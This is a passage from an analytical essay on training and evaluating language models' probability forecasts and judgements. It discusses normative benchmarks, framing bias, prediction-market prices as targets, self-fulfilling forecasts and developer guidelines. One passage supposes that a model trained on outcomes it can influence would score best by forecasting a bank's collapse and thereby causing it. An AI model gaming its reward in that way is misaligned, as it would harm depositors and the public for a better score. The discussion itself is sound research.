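Stanovich and West's test gives strange results for language models. In the experiment by Bini and colleagues, larger models' answers matched Bayes' rule more often than smaller models' did, but matched expected utility theory less often. By their reasoning, Stanovich and West would have to count this as support for Bayes' rule and evidence against expected utility theory. But a model's answers can match a standard without the model understanding it. Its training data may have included more textbooks that teach the standard, or its developers may have trained it to follow the standard.

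Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, object to the whole approach. They doubt that facts about how able people answer can show how anyone ought to answer. They make the same complaint about Oaksford and Chater, whom they read as arguing, roughly, that Bayes' rule is the right norm because people reason approximately as it prescribes and this serves them well. They also point out that almost every reasoning task has more than one candidate norm, and that experiments can decide between theories of how people think but not between norms. They want psychologists to describe reasoning and stop grading it. *A role for normativism* (2011), a reply to their article, accepts this for some research questions but holds that others need norms.

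Developers can't just describe a model's judgements, because training requires a target. Elqayam and Evans distinguish evaluations, such as "Poverty should not exist", from directions, such as "You must take the second exit from the roundabout", which holds only for drivers who want to get to a certain place. Their criticism concerns evaluations, so a developer can still defend a benchmark as a direction. If lenders want to lose less money, for example, a model should give them probabilities that match default rates. Data can show whether it does, but not whose goals the model should serve.

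### Thorstad's middle position

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) is optimistic that models lack many of the biases attributed to them, but he accepts the biases that are supported by good evidence. Besides the drug and card experiments, he defends models against the charge of anchoring on code in their prompts.

He accepts that framing effects are real and undesirable. In a classic problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Their preference changes depending on whether the programmes are described by how many people will be saved or how many will die. Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller found the same pattern in language models in 2023. The charge of framing bias is harder to answer than the others because it doesn't depend on a disputed benchmark. Both descriptions present the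 same programmes, so whichever programme is better, a model that changes its choice with the wording is wrong under one of them.

One of Thorstad's arguments for optimism is weak. He suggests that if a language model shows the same apparent bias as people despite working very differently from a brain, this is some evidence that the "bias" is a sensible response to the problem. But language models learn from what people write, so they could just as well have copied a human mistake. The argument would be stronger for a system that had never seen human judgements.

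His advice on evaluation is more useful. He would test models in the settings where people use them and measure accuracy, speed and resilience as well as bias. A bias that appears only in artificial prompts may not be worth removing if the training makes the model worse at the tasks people use it for.

### When training removes the deviation but not the error

Even if the benchmark is right and the model has the same evidence, a deviation may not be worth correcting. Suppose a model immediately gives a 60% chance of rain, and would reach the correct 64% after another page of reasoning. The correction improves the expected Brier score by 0.0016. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 30% gains nothing from it and has to wait longer, but the same four percentage points could matter to an insurer with a million policies. The time and computation that reasoning requires are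 therefore a reason to vary the amount of reasoning with the stakes. As with anchoring, they do not excuse errors that the model could avoid without extra reasoning.

Nor does every deviation show an error, as with the perfect judges in Dorst's simulations who looked overconfident on hard tests.

A more serious problem is that training acts on a model's stated estimates and may leave the underlying belief unchanged. Suppose a developer trains a model to give software start-ups a 61% chance of survival instead of 70%. A lender can check whether the belief has changed by asking related questions, such as how many of 100 such companies will close or which of two loans to make. If those answers still imply 70%, training has changed little beyond the model's direct answer about survival. Both outcomes occurred in the flight experiment. Gemma acquired an estimate of the traveller's preferences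 that it could use elsewhere, but Qwen apparently did not.

A better report is still useful to someone who only reads the number, but it is less useful, and possibly misleading, if the model also makes the loans.

### Market prices, crowds and experts

For many questions there is no agreed probability model and no outcome yet, but there is a market price, an average of several forecasts or an official estimate. These are attractive targets because they are already available and much less noisy than outcomes. If the right probability is 70%, an outcome of 0 or 1 has an average squared distance of 0.21 from it, while a price of 75 cents has a squared distance of 0.0025. A developer would need to average 84 outcomes to get as close. But if prices for such questions are always five points too high, collecting more outcomes will reduce the error and collecting more prices won't.

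In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents does not necessarily mean that the event has a 60% probability. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) works out what can be inferred from a price under simple assumptions. Traders maximise their expected winnings, and they have fixed budgets that are unrelated to their beliefs. Anyone who thinks the event's probability is higher than the price then spends their whole budget betting on it, and everyone else bets against it.

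Suppose there are 100 traders with $1 each, and 60 of them think the event has a chance of more than 60%. At a price of 60 cents, they buy 60 / 0.60 = 100 contracts. The other 40 buy 40 / 0.40 = 100 of the opposite contracts, so the market balances. The price shows that 60% of the traders think the chance is above 60%. It doesn't show what they think on average:

- If those 60 traders all say just over 60% and the other 40 say 0%, the average belief is about 36%.
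- If the 60 traders are certain of the event and the other 40 say just under 60%, the average is about 84%.

At a price of p, the average belief can be anywhere between p² and 2p − p². That range is 25% to 75% at 50 cents and 81% to 99% at 90 cents.

These are extreme cases. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz reply in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that, in a broad class of models, prices are usually close to traders' average belief. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, likewise traces the puzzle to Manski's assumption that traders don't mind risk. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper something of a red herring, because supporters of these markets claim only that prices predict events well, perhaps better than anything else.

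Predictive success is what matters for training, but prices also have known faults as predictors. Manski cites evidence from horse racing that favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders less often. A model trained to match such prices would learn the bettors' bias.

Even the exact average belief can be the wrong target. Suppose an event has a prior of 50%, and three experts each have independent evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the three together give odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If the experts had all read the same report, 70% would be right. The average is the same in both cases, so a model trained to reproduce it could not learn to distinguish them.

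A model that never disagrees with the consensus is also useless as a second opinion. Suppose the consensus and a model's forecasts are each typically off by 10 points, but their errors are independent. The average of the two is then typically off by only 7 points. If the model copies the consensus, the average is still off by 10, and a user who sees the two agree may feel more certain for no reason. The problem is worse if traders consult the model, because a mistaken market price repeated as the model's forecast looks like confirmation.

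Ignoring the consensus would be just as bad. A market price is evidence, like the librarian's number in the anchoring example, and it deserves more weight when the model has little other information. A developer could put the price in the prompt and use the outcome as the label. The model would then learn to stay close to the price where the market is usually accurate and to depart from it where the market tends to be wrong. An official estimate could be used the same way. If an agency revises its figures once a year, there is good reason for a model with this month's data to give a different estimate.

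### Forecasts that change the outcome

This section has so far assumed that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm. If a widely read model puts the chance above 30%, they withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 99% chance of failing. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be calibrated, because each would lead customers to act in a way that makes it correct. Jackson and LaFore mention philosophers who think more than one answer is rational when a belief is true only if someone holds it.

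A Brier score distinguishes between the two forecasts but favours the wrong one. The expected score, where lower is better, is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the forecast of 5% and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. A model trained on outcomes it can influence would therefore score best by announcing the collapse and causing it.

In other cases no single forecast is right. Suppose a measles outbreak has a 60% chance without a vaccination campaign and a 10% chance with one, and the city starts a campaign whenever the forecast is 50% or higher. If the forecast is 60%, the city starts a campaign and the chance falls to 10%. If the forecast is 10%, the city doesn't start one and the chance stays at 60%. The useful answer gives both probabilities.

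Most of the training experiments avoid this problem because the events had already happened, or because nobody acted on the forecasts. A developer who trains on live forecasts could keep the ones used for training private. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the campaign also helps, but only one of them can be checked against an outcome. If cities start campaigns mainly where the danger is greatest, the recorded outcomes will make the campaigns look less effective than they are.

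### What developers ask for

Developers' guidelines ask in general terms for calibration. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says they should be calibrated about their own confidence, and that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. This conflicts with treating expert consensus as the correct answer to every question.

OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Damani and colleagues' reward produces the same order. It gives 1 for a right answer at 100% confidence, 0.75 for a right answer at 50%, 0 for no answer, −0.25 for a wrong answer at 50% and −1 for a wrong answer at 100%. But many other rewards produce this order, including some that encourage overconfidence, so a developer needs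 more than the ranking to train for calibration.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A developer can test a model against a standard that played no part in its training. For example, a model trained on computed posteriors can be tested against actual outcomes. In the stock experiment, the average forecast revealed an error that the measure of trend-chasing could not detect. But detecting a bias of five percentage points in forecasts of around 70% takes about 340 independent outcomes, and start-up outcomes take five years to arrive. If the developer keeps whichever version of the model does best on the test, the test has become part of the training, and the next check requires new data.

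Comparing a model with several benchmarks makes it easier to see which deviations are errors. If a model gives a start-up a 90% chance of succeeding, and the posterior, the record of similar companies and a panel of analysts all give about 60%, the model is probably wrong. Benchmarks that agree may still be wrong together, for instance if the analysts took their estimate from the same statistics that went into the posterior. If the benchmarks disagree, the developer should find out why before training on any of them. But if the developer leaves out all the disputed questions, the model gets no practice on the kind of question where it most needs judgement.

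Stating the benchmark's assumptions in the prompt removes misunderstandings. Sun and colleagues could have told the models that only the number of features mattered, and GPT-5.5 would then have had no reason to look for exact matches. But users rarely state their assumptions, and a model that always receives them in training learns to apply the assumptions it is given but not to choose its own.

The remaining option is to train on the benchmark's uncertainty. For the software start-up, the posterior was 61% with one base rate and 67% with the other. Using each as the target half the time won't teach a model that the answer is disputed, because the Brier score then rewards the average, 64%. Doing the same with Anna's three candidate answers would reward 46%, which hides how far apart they are. The target would have to be the whole set of answers, each with the assumption behind it, or a probability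 for each answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' training on whole posteriors. Someone then has to judge how plausible each assumption is, and that judgement could also be wrong. A reward that accepts anything within a range wouldn't train the model to be more precise when the evidence allows it.

Many users will want a single number anyway. Whether the range matters depends on the decision they face. A lender who requires at least a 55% chance of survival can approve the start-up's loan under either base rate. A lender who requires 65% should first find out more about the company.
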